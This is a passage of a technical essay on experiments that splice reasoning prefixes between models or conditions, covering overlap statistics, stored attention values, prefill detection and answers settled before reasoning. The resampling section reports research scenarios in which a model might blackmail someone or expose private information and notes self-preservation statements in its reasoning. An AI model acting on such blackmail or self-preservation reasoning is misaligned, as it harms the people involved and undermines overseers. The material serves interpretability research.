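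The recovery rate is also meaningful only when there is a substantial gap between the base and trained models. In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues estimated the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts as 61.64% for the base model, 61.40% for the trained model and 67.50% for the mixture. Training produced no gain on this measure, so the formula gives a meaningless −2,400%. The mixture's single-attempt accuracy is similar to the trained model's, but its chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts was 6.1 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0).

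### A few decisions, or judgement about when to make them

One interpretation is that training changes a small number of decisions and leaves the rest of the model's reasoning largely unchanged. Meng and colleagues found that where the base and trained models differed strongly, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for one trained version and over 90% for the other.

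For example, one AIME 2025 problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. In one response with replacements, the model found 51 pairs in one family of solutions and 67 in another, and added them to get 118. The base model's top choice for the next token was the start of a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The response then checked for overlap, found that (0, 0) belonged to both families, and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of that check, but it never reached 117 in 16 attempts without replacements.

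The other interpretation is that training improves the model's judgement about when such a step is needed. "Wait" helped after the 118, while rules that inserted it at similar-looking points cut accuracy by more than half. The trained model's choice depends on all the text so far. It supplied 4% of the tokens, but the software had to run it at every position, and it determined both where to intervene and what to write. A small number of replacements therefore doesn't mean that training taught the model something simple.

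Finding where the models differ is fairly easy. A classifier that relied mainly on the base model's uncertainty identified the positions with the largest differences with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98. Choosing the right token at those positions is harder. Many of them also involve only wording, so being able to find them does not mean being able to recognise when a solution needs a check.

Raising a doubt isn't always enough either. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, a borrowed "Wait" led the model to correctly question whether the diagonals had to lie along the axes, but the response still used that assumption and got the wrong answer.

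The two interpretations are compatible. A model with better judgement could differ from its base model at only a few points in each response, much as the models trained on controlled arithmetic learned which strategy suited which problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't run, a sharper test. It would keep only the reflective words the trained model inserts, where it inserts them, and compare the results with those from a rule that inserts such words equally often. If the positions matter, the trained model's placement should do clearly better.

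### Passing partial reasoning to another model

Models can also use reasoning from a model they weren't trained from. In *Reasoning that Travels*, three stronger models wrote traces and four weaker ones used them. The weaker models scored between 15.6% and 45.6% on AIME by themselves. With a complete trace, they came within an average of 0.17 points of the model that wrote it. A complete trace leaves little to do, so the shorter prefixes are more informative.

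When the weaker models had to answer immediately on AIME, their accuracies were almost identical at every cut, which is consistent with mostly copying answers from the text. On the broader questions of MMLU-Pro, their accuracies differed even with no prefix, and the models' ranking stayed roughly the same through much of the trace. The same prefixes can therefore appear to matter a lot or a little, depending on how well the receiving model can answer without them.

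The researchers wanted to know what helps free continuations succeed before the answer appears in the prefix, so they examined 494 AIME prefixes that were the first to lead a weaker model to the right answer on problems it couldn't solve unaided. Another model labelled 235 of them as mainly setting up an approach and 234 as containing concrete intermediate results, with 25 unclear. Its labels matched a manual check in 42 of 50 cases. So a prefix effect between models can come from a better approach or from work already done. Some of these first successes may also be luck, since each model had several chances along a trace and the score at each was a majority vote over only five continuations.

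The direction of transfer matters too. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools. When a stronger model took over a weaker model's unfinished task along with the full record of its work, the stronger model recovered less than half of its quality advantage, in both model families tested. Discarding the record recovered more. But when a weaker model took over from a stronger one, removing the record while keeping the stronger model's file edits lowered quality. An experimenter who measured only one mixed score would miss this asymmetry.

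*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a base model with its trained version on search tasks. Each model wrote final answers from fixed search results produced by one of the two. The reported swaps changed accuracy by only 1.3 and 1.8 points on about 80 questions, or roughly one question each. The experiment also used only search results from successful runs, which, like any filter for correct responses, would hide an advantage that came from searching badly less often.

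### Explanations from before and after training

Transfer can also test whether training has made a model's reasoning more useful to other models. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models with reinforcement learning on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark on calculating clinical values from patient notes. They gave each model's reasoning, from before and after training, to the same five other models. To limit copying, they first had another model remove any explicit statement of the answer.

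| Model that wrote the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other five | Agreement among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 11% | 30% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after | 45% | 44% | 46% |

The models that use the reasoning stay the same, so any change in their accuracy comes from the text. Training made Llama's reasoning much more useful, raising the other models' accuracy by 19 points. Training did not make DeepSeek's reasoning more useful, and the other models scored about as well with no reasoning text (29%). DeepSeek's own accuracy rose by seven points, which might mean it became better at using its own text. But each score has a reported error of three to four points, so the rise could be chance.

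Agreement increased for both models, but it includes agreement on wrong answers. DeepSeek's reasoning led the other models to the same answer more often without making them more accurate. Someone who measured only agreement would have concluded that training improved the transferred reasoning in both cases.

### Variance shares for text and model

With many models, one can give every reasoning text to every model and calculate how much of the variation comes from the text and how much from the model. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The questions were deliberately ambiguous, and 100 people had answered each one, so the researchers could compare a model's probabilities for the three options with the spread of human answers.

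They described the 49 scores as a sum:

score(i, j) = overall average + effect of model i + effect of text j + residual

The variance share for text is the sum of the squared text effects over all 49 cells, divided by the sum of the squared differences between each score and the overall average. The share for the model is calculated the same way, and the residual contains any interaction between text and model.

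On one set of questions, MNLI, text accounted for 99.5% of the variance in accuracy. When the models used their own reasoning, their accuracies ranged only from 60.9% to 68.9%, so the 99.5% is a share of differences of about that size, not of the correct answers.

A variance share also depends on which texts and models are in the comparison. Suppose two models score 70% and 71% with one text, and 60% and 61% with another. Text accounts for 99% of the variance. If the models score 69% and 70% with a different second text, the share for text falls to 50%, although the models still differ by one point.

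The result changes with the outcome measure. Chen and colleagues also measured how well each model's ranking of the options matched the human ranking. The model accounted for 71.1% of the variance in this match on MNLI and 81.7% on a second dataset, SNLI, so the paper's summary figure of over 80% for ranking fits only SNLI. For the distance between the model's probabilities and the human ones, the model accounted for 83.3% of the variance on MNLI and 67.7% on SNLI.

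This is probably because the reasoning usually ends by naming one option, which determines the top choice but does little to determine the order of the others. A third set had only two options, so choosing one also determined the ranking, and text accounted for 99.4% of the variance in both accuracy and ranking.

The cut point matters as much here as in the two-condition design. On MNLI, the share of accuracy variance due to the text was 4.3% when the reasoning was cut halfway, 65.2% at the 90% cut and 99.5% at the end. The researchers forced an answer at each cut and left stated conclusions in the text, so much of the 99.5% probably reflects models copying an answer already in the text.

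Pal and colleagues report accuracies for five models, each using its own and the others' reasoning with the stated answers removed. The same calculation on those 25 scores gives 66% for the text, 20% for the model and 14% for the residual. The task and models are different, and each score comes from only 100 questions, so removing the answers may not explain the whole difference. But 99% is clearly not a general figure for how much reasoning text determines accuracy.

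## Checking whether a fixed prefix really holds the reasoning fixed

Using a crossed score assumes that a prefix carries the same reasoning wherever the model continues it, but the experimenter holds only the text fixed. When the prompt or the model changes, the model computes different internal states for the same text. The text may also be something the model would hardly ever write under the new condition, and some models can detect this. Each of these can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

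### The same text with different internal states

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, stores intermediate values for every token it processes. It uses a mechanism called attention to draw on these values when processing later tokens. The values depend on all the earlier text, including the prompt.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, changed these stored values while keeping the words the same. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. The models answered "Paris" and said it came from the document when the document was about France's capital. They gave the same answer but said it came from their own knowledge when the document was irrelevant. The researchers then copied the stored values for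 the question and answer from one run into the other before asking about the source. In every eligible case, the model's report matched the run the values came from. Removing or replacing the document at that stage never changed the report.

Stored values can therefore carry information that the words lack. But the outcome was a one-word report in a dialogue of under 300 tokens, which is very different from an accuracy gap on olympiad problems.

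*MEMENTO* (2026) did measure accuracy. It trained Qwen3-8B to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then hid the block, but the model normally kept the values it had stored for the summary while the block was visible. In a second version, the software recomputed those values from the prompt and the summaries alone. The summary text was the same, but accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model was trained with the original values, not the recomputed ones.

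In a second test, *MEMENTO* put a random five-digit passcode into a block. The summary didn't mention the passcode, but a small classifier recovered 60–70% of its digits from the summary's stored values, compared with 10% by chance. The classifier still recovered 23–27% from the next summary, which the model wrote after losing access to the block.

In an ordinary fixed-prefix experiment, the full prompt and prefix stay in the context. They determine the stored values, so continuing a response under its own condition recreates those values, apart from rounding. If a system hides earlier reasoning, the saved text is incomplete, and A(0, 0) would probably be lower than the accuracy of uninterrupted responses.

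Whether the recomputation is a problem depends on the claim. The Shakespeare plays can affect a continuation directly, when later tokens attend to them, and indirectly, by changing the values stored for the prefix. If the question is whether the plays change how the model continues a given text, the continuation effect rightly includes both.

It becomes a confound if someone reads A(1, 0) as showing all the harm the plays had done by the cut. Removing the plays from the prompt also replaces the stored values, which undoes any harm carried by those values but not by the words. The prefix effect therefore includes only the harm in the text, and the rest counts towards the continuation effect.

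Copying stored values between runs could separate the two. Afendulev and colleagues used documents with equal token counts so that every later token had the same position in both runs. The Shakespeare experiment would likewise need a harmless text of the same length in place of an empty prompt. With the prefix text fixed, combining each of two prompts with each of two sets of stored values gives four experimental conditions. This requires an open-weight model and makes little sense between two different models, because one model generally can't use another's stored values.

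### How long the first token matters

In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forced opening affects length and accuracy only through the text that follows it, in which case its influence would end once that text is fixed. They used three models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. They replaced the first token of reasoning traces, kept the next 49 to 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. In these models, "Okay" and "Alright" usually begin long traces, and "To" and "First" begin short ones.

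The table gives results on MATH-500 with 199 tokens kept after the replaced one. "Before" refers to the unchanged prefix.

| Model | New first token | Remaining tokens, before | Remaining tokens, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | "To" in a long trace | 3,343 | 1,968 | 78.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-7B | "To" in a long trace | 2,796 | 2,278 | 88.6% | 88.2% |
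| Llama-8B | "To" in a long trace | 3,101 | 2,368 | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen-1.5B | "Okay" in a short trace | 266 | 2,260 | 62.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen-7B | "Okay" in a short trace | 240 | 1,104 | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Llama-8B | "Okay" in a short trace | 278 | 1,992 | 53.4% | 66.8% |

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in length, but accuracy matters more here. In the last three rows, a single token 199 tokens before the cut changed accuracy by 8 to 13 points.

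The edited prefixes may read oddly, since a sentence written after "Okay" now follows "To". But this disruption alone probably doesn't explain the change in length, because swapping the token in either direction moved lengths towards what is typical of the new token. The size of the effect varies a lot. On the HumanEval programming problems, the short-trace openings reduced the remaining length by only 5–13%. On GSM8K, "Okay" lengthened Qwen-7B's short traces from 43 to 75 remaining tokens and left accuracy about the same.

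The first token's influence acts mostly at a small number of later positions. Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities under two first tokens, keeping the rest of the text the same, and found that 10% of positions accounted for 69–82% of the total difference. When they stopped the model from attending to the first token at the most sensitive positions, the length gap between traces starting with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51–96%. Blocking attention at every third position affected more of the trace but reduced the gap less.

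Two prefixes that look identical near the cut can therefore lead to different continuations. The saved text has to start at the first token, so a script that strips a leading "Okay" or a line break as formatting changes the prefix. The opening's influence counts towards the prefix effect at every later cut, even though part of it acts on tokens the model writes after the cut. The prompt comes before the opening and could have the same kind of lasting influence. But the evidence comes from three related models, and Liu and colleagues don't claim the finding holds for others.

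### Prefixes that one condition would hardly ever produce

A prefix that is common under condition 1 may be almost impossible under condition 0. The model will still continue it, so A(1, 0) can be measured, but it partly describes behaviour that would almost never occur under condition 0.

Medical researchers use the term positivity, or overlap, for the requirement that every relevant case can occur under both treatments. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) distinguishes structural violations, where some group could never receive one of the treatments, from practical violations, where the group could have received it but nobody in the sample did. A prompt that forbids code creates something close to a structural violation for prefixes written in Python. A practical violation occurs when, for example, ten samples happen not to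 include a rare opening.

In an observational study, poor overlap usually shows up as very wide error bars. In a fixed-prefix experiment, the error bars can be narrow even when overlap is poor, because the experimenter can supply any prefix and get a precise score for it.

The model's own probabilities show how severe the problem is. One pass over the text under each condition gives the probability of every prefix token, and

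log ratio of h = Σ_t [log p_1(h_t | x, earlier tokens) − log p_0(h_t | x, earlier tokens)]

The ratio of the two probabilities matters more than either one, because any particular text of 1,000 tokens is extremely unlikely under both conditions. Even an average difference of 0.01 per token in natural-log probability adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which makes the text about 22,000 times less probable under condition 0 than under the other condition.

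Each prefix from condition 1 can then get a weight w = p_0 / p_1. Averaging the success rates under condition 0 with these weights should reproduce A(0, 0), which is a useful check on short prefixes. The effective sample size tells how many prefixes contribute to that average:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With ten prefixes, nine weighted 0.2 and one weighted 8.2, the effective sample size is only about 1.5. If the log ratios are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2, 100 prefixes have an effective sample size of about two. Long prefixes will nearly always fail this test, even when the two conditions produce similar reasoning in slightly different words.

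*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) suggests that unlikely wording does not always mean unlikely reasoning. It trained a model by reinforcement learning on problems with a solution from another model or an older policy in the context. The model got better at solving the problem that the solution answered, but the probability of the supplied text barely rose, because the model had come to prefer a different wording that also led to the right answer.

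For long prefixes, it is more informative to compare the average log probability per token of the foreign text with that of the model's own text. Suppose condition 0's own prefixes average −0.30. Prefixes from condition 1 that average −0.32 are unremarkable, while an average of −1.5 suggests strange text. The experimenter should also record the least likely token, since an average can hide a bizarre opening. Strategy frequencies should be compared too, because familiar wording can still express an approach that the model never takes.

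A paraphrase control estimates how much unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy. The experimenter has another model reword condition 0's prefixes, keeping every step, and then continues them under condition 0. A five-point drop in accuracy would mean that wording alone can lower a mixed score by about that much. If the drop is small, unfamiliar wording is a less likely explanation for low mixed scores.

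Two other results suggest that the direction of the bias is hard to guess. In *Thinking Seeds* (2026), an earlier training checkpoint wrote the first half of each response and the final model wrote the rest. With fewer than eight attempts per problem, this had no consistent advantage over letting the final model write everything, but with eight or more it solved more problems on the harder benchmarks. So prefixes that a model rarely writes can help it. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested how 15 open-weight models handle text in their reasoning that they did not write. It found that benchmark performance did not account for this ability, so the stronger of two models may lose more from the swap.

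### What restricting to shared prefixes costs

One remedy is to keep only prefixes that are reasonably likely under both conditions. In this invented example, that would exclude a kind of prefix that condition 1 produces and condition 0 never does.

| Prefix | Share, condition 0 | Share, condition 1 | Accuracy, condition 0 | Accuracy, condition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
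| Only under condition 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.61. A(1, 0), the accuracy with the new prefixes and the old way of continuing them, is 0.68, so the prefix effect is −0.12 and the continuation effect is −0.07. If the experimenter keeps only the shared prefixes, the gap shrinks to −0.05 and is entirely a continuation effect. It shrinks because the experimenter has removed the new prefixes, which caused most of the loss.

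Statisticians know this problem well. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) explains that trimming the sample changes the target to the effect in the group that remains. In a simulated example in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025), the trimmed estimate moved further from the true value as overlap got worse. A result for shared prefixes is worth reporting, but only alongside the full result and the share of prefixes removed.

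Overlap can be much better in one direction than in the other. In the example, A(0, 1) uses only shared prefixes, which condition 1 also writes 60% of the time. The ordering based on A(0, 1) gives a continuation effect of −0.05 and a prefix effect of −0.14, without relying on text that the continuing condition would never produce. It still makes sense to report both orderings, but the one with better overlap should get more weight.

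If the experimenter disregards the 0.50 in the table, A(1, 0) could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.88, and the prefix effect anywhere from −0.32 to +0.08. Both ranges are 0.40 wide, which is the fraction of prefixes that are unshared.

*Doubly Robust Functional Representation Learning for Longitudinal Causal Inference with Irregular Histories* (2026) gives a compact overlap report for a medical study. It lists a minimum effective sample size of about 2,408, no cases outside the chosen limits, and the same result when the estimate was repeated at three limits. A fixed-prefix study can report the same three things for each cut.

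### Whether models notice foreign text

A model that recognises a prefix as foreign might reject it and start its reasoning again. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, on which each model had a stable preference. They inserted text arguing for the other option, then measured detection, where the model reports when asked afterwards that the text was not its own, and resistance, where its final answer departs from what the text argued for.

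Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of the reasoning insertions and never flagged its own text, which gives a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, where chance is 50%. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions. Under the most favourable prompting, it detected 95%.

Across models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Opus 4.5 resisted without flagging anything in 25% of cases, so counting flags would miss about half of the resistance. Differences in style mainly affected detection, while resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

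That makes resistance ambiguous in an accuracy experiment. A model that abandons a wrong solution may have found the mistake, which is good reasoning and belongs in the continuation effect. To show that foreignness matters, an experiment would have to find that the model abandons foreign prefixes more often than equally flawed ones of its own.

The models also used superficial cues. One evaluation tool had put hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its judgement. On software tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Asking a model whether it wrote a prefix therefore partly measures whether the prefix looks good.

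Open reasoning models did much worse on technical questions. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model on science, general knowledge and competition maths. In the test closest to a fixed-prefix experiment, they gave each model the first half of a trace and told it that the text might have been changed. In half of the cases, they had paraphrased the text, swapped in another model's reasoning, or inserted an irrelevant step. Detection accuracy was usually only modestly above 50%, and the difference was often not significant. For paraphrases and swaps, accuracy was sometimes below 50%. Without the warning, the models performed at chance.

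In a separate test with complete traces, the models detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so they were probably detecting odd reasoning rather than departures from their own style.

Spontaneous detection also seems rare elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues simply asked 14 models to continue conversations with a replaced turn, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the replacement. I therefore don't expect detection to matter much in most experiments with open models. But neither study covers the strongest current models, and detection may improve.

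The bias is easy to work out if a model that notices a foreign prefix ignores it and starts afresh with enough tokens left. Let d be the share of foreign prefixes it rejects, regardless of their quality. Then

measured A(1, 0) = (1 − d) × true A(1, 0) + d × A(0, 0)

The measured prefix effect is (1 − d) times the true one. In the counting example, with d = 0.35, the prefix effect shrinks from −0.09 to about −0.06, and the continuation effect grows from −0.08 to −0.11. The other ordering understates the prefix effect by the same factor. If rejecting the text also wastes tokens or makes the continuation hesitant, both mixed scores fall further, and each condition may falsely appear to do best with its own prefixes.

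To check whether the model rejects a prefix, the experimenter can count how often it starts over within, say, 200 tokens of the cut, with separate counts for its own prefixes and foreign ones. Any question about who wrote the prefix should come after the answer, in a separate run, because Wang and colleagues found that warning models in advance made them more likely to detect and resist foreign text, and also made them suspicious of genuine text.

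### Resampling instead of editing

Many experiments on chains of thought insert a handwritten sentence and check whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues argue that this can understate how much a step matters, because the model may ignore or overwrite a sentence that doesn't fit its context. They instead sample many continuations from the point of interest and keep those whose next sentence has the desired meaning, so the text is something the model could plausibly have written there.

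They compared the two approaches in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar ideas, taken from four sources: their own writing, other models, the same model in other contexts, and resampling in place. The effects of sentences from the first three sources clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model showed no reaction in the text right after the insertion in 11% of cases with resampled sentences, compared with 24–28% with the others.

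On maths problems, the contrast was much weaker and partly reversed. The model showed no reaction to 32% of resampled sentences, compared with 9% of handwritten ones, but the average rated effect was slightly higher for resampling (3.84 against 3.49 on a five-point scale). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. These results are therefore only moderate evidence against using handwritten text in experiments on maths accuracy.

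The model may also write a removed step again later. Suppose a check raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, but the model restores it in 75% of continuations. Removing the check then lowers accuracy only to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, so the check appears to add 10 points instead of 40.

Macar and colleagues measure this tendency with a resilience score:

1. Remove the sentence and generate a new continuation.
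2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning, using a numerical measure of similarity.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, resample from that sentence and add one to the score.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, or after a set number of rounds.

In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than for any other category. Macar and colleagues then measured each sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never came back. Self-preservation statements still had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

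Keeping only the continuations that don't restore a removed check selects for more than the missing check. A model may not restore it because the solution is too simple to need it, or because the attempt has already gone badly wrong. The score also depends on the similarity measure and its threshold.

Resampling cannot replace a crossed experiment. A(1, 0) requires prefixes from condition 1, but new samples under condition 0 follow condition 0's distribution. The experimenter could avoid foreign wording by searching those samples for openings that match condition 1's in content, but an opening with a 1% chance takes 100 samples to find on average, and one that never occurs can't be found. Resampling takes a lot of compute even without this search. It also works only with text, so it can't separate the influence of the words from that of the stored values.

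### Answers settled before the reasoning

The two effects are easiest to interpret when the model works out its answer as it writes. If the model has already settled on an answer from the question alone, the reasoning may be more of a by-product.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether a model's final answer could be predicted before its reasoning began, using five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. A simple classifier predicted the answer from the model's internal state just before the reasoning. Its AUROC was at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning usually improved accuracy most.

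A good prediction doesn't prove that the model had decided, since the state might only contain features of the question that lead to the answer later. Cox and colleagues therefore replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning, the answer changed much more often, in 52–78% of cases on the anachronism questions. The models often followed the reasoning they were given on those questions, even though they didn't need any to reach their answer.

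If the model ignores the prefix and gives the answer it had already settled on, the prefix effect in a crossed experiment is close to zero and the whole accuracy gap counts as a continuation effect. Calling this "worse execution of the same reasoning" would be wrong, because the new condition changed the answer directly.

If the model follows the prefix, the opposite error is possible. Suppose unrelated text in the prompt makes the model settle on a wrong answer, and the model then writes reasoning to support it. Moving that reasoning to the clean prompt also moves the wrong answer and produces a large prefix effect. The estimate correctly measures what the reasoning can do, but in the original run the reasoning resulted from the mistake rather than causing it.

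Reasoning models seem less prone to settling on an answer before they reason. For GPT-OSS 20B, the classifier's early predictions were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms. Pushing the model's internal state along the direction the classifier found had a negligible effect, though it often flipped the other models' answers. This evidence comes from one model on short questions, so an experimenter should still measure accuracy without reasoning under both conditions. If most of the gap appears without reasoning, the crossed scores are weak evidence about reasoning. If accuracy without reasoning is near zero, as on hard competition problems, a correct answer settled in advance can't explain much.

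### A diagnostic for each failure

Several failures can lower both mixed scores, so the experimenter can't identify the cause from the four scores alone. The checks in the table distinguish these failures better, and most can reuse existing continuations.

| Possible failure | Check | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values carry information missing from the saved text | Continue saved prefixes under their own condition. With open weights, also copy stored values between prompts of equal length. | A(0, 0) falls below uninterrupted accuracy, or results follow the copied values while the text stays the same. |
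| An early token still influences the continuation | Change only the first token and keep the rest of the prefix. | Remaining length or accuracy shifts towards what is typical of the new token. |
| The continuing condition would hardly ever write the prefix | Compare token probabilities with those of the condition's own prefixes, and run the paraphrase control. | Foreign text is far more surprising, and rewording the model's own prefixes lowers accuracy. |
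| The model rejects foreign text | Count fresh starts soon after the cut, for foreign prefixes and equally flawed ones of its own. | Fresh starts are more common after foreign prefixes, and mixed scores move towards the continuing condition's ordinary accuracy. |
| A removed step comes back | Search each continuation for the removed content. | The average effect is small, but it is larger where the content stays absent. |
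| The answer was settled before the reasoning | Ask for answers with no reasoning under both conditions. | Most of the gap is already present, and success rates hardly differ between prefixes for the same problem unless the model copies their conclusions. |
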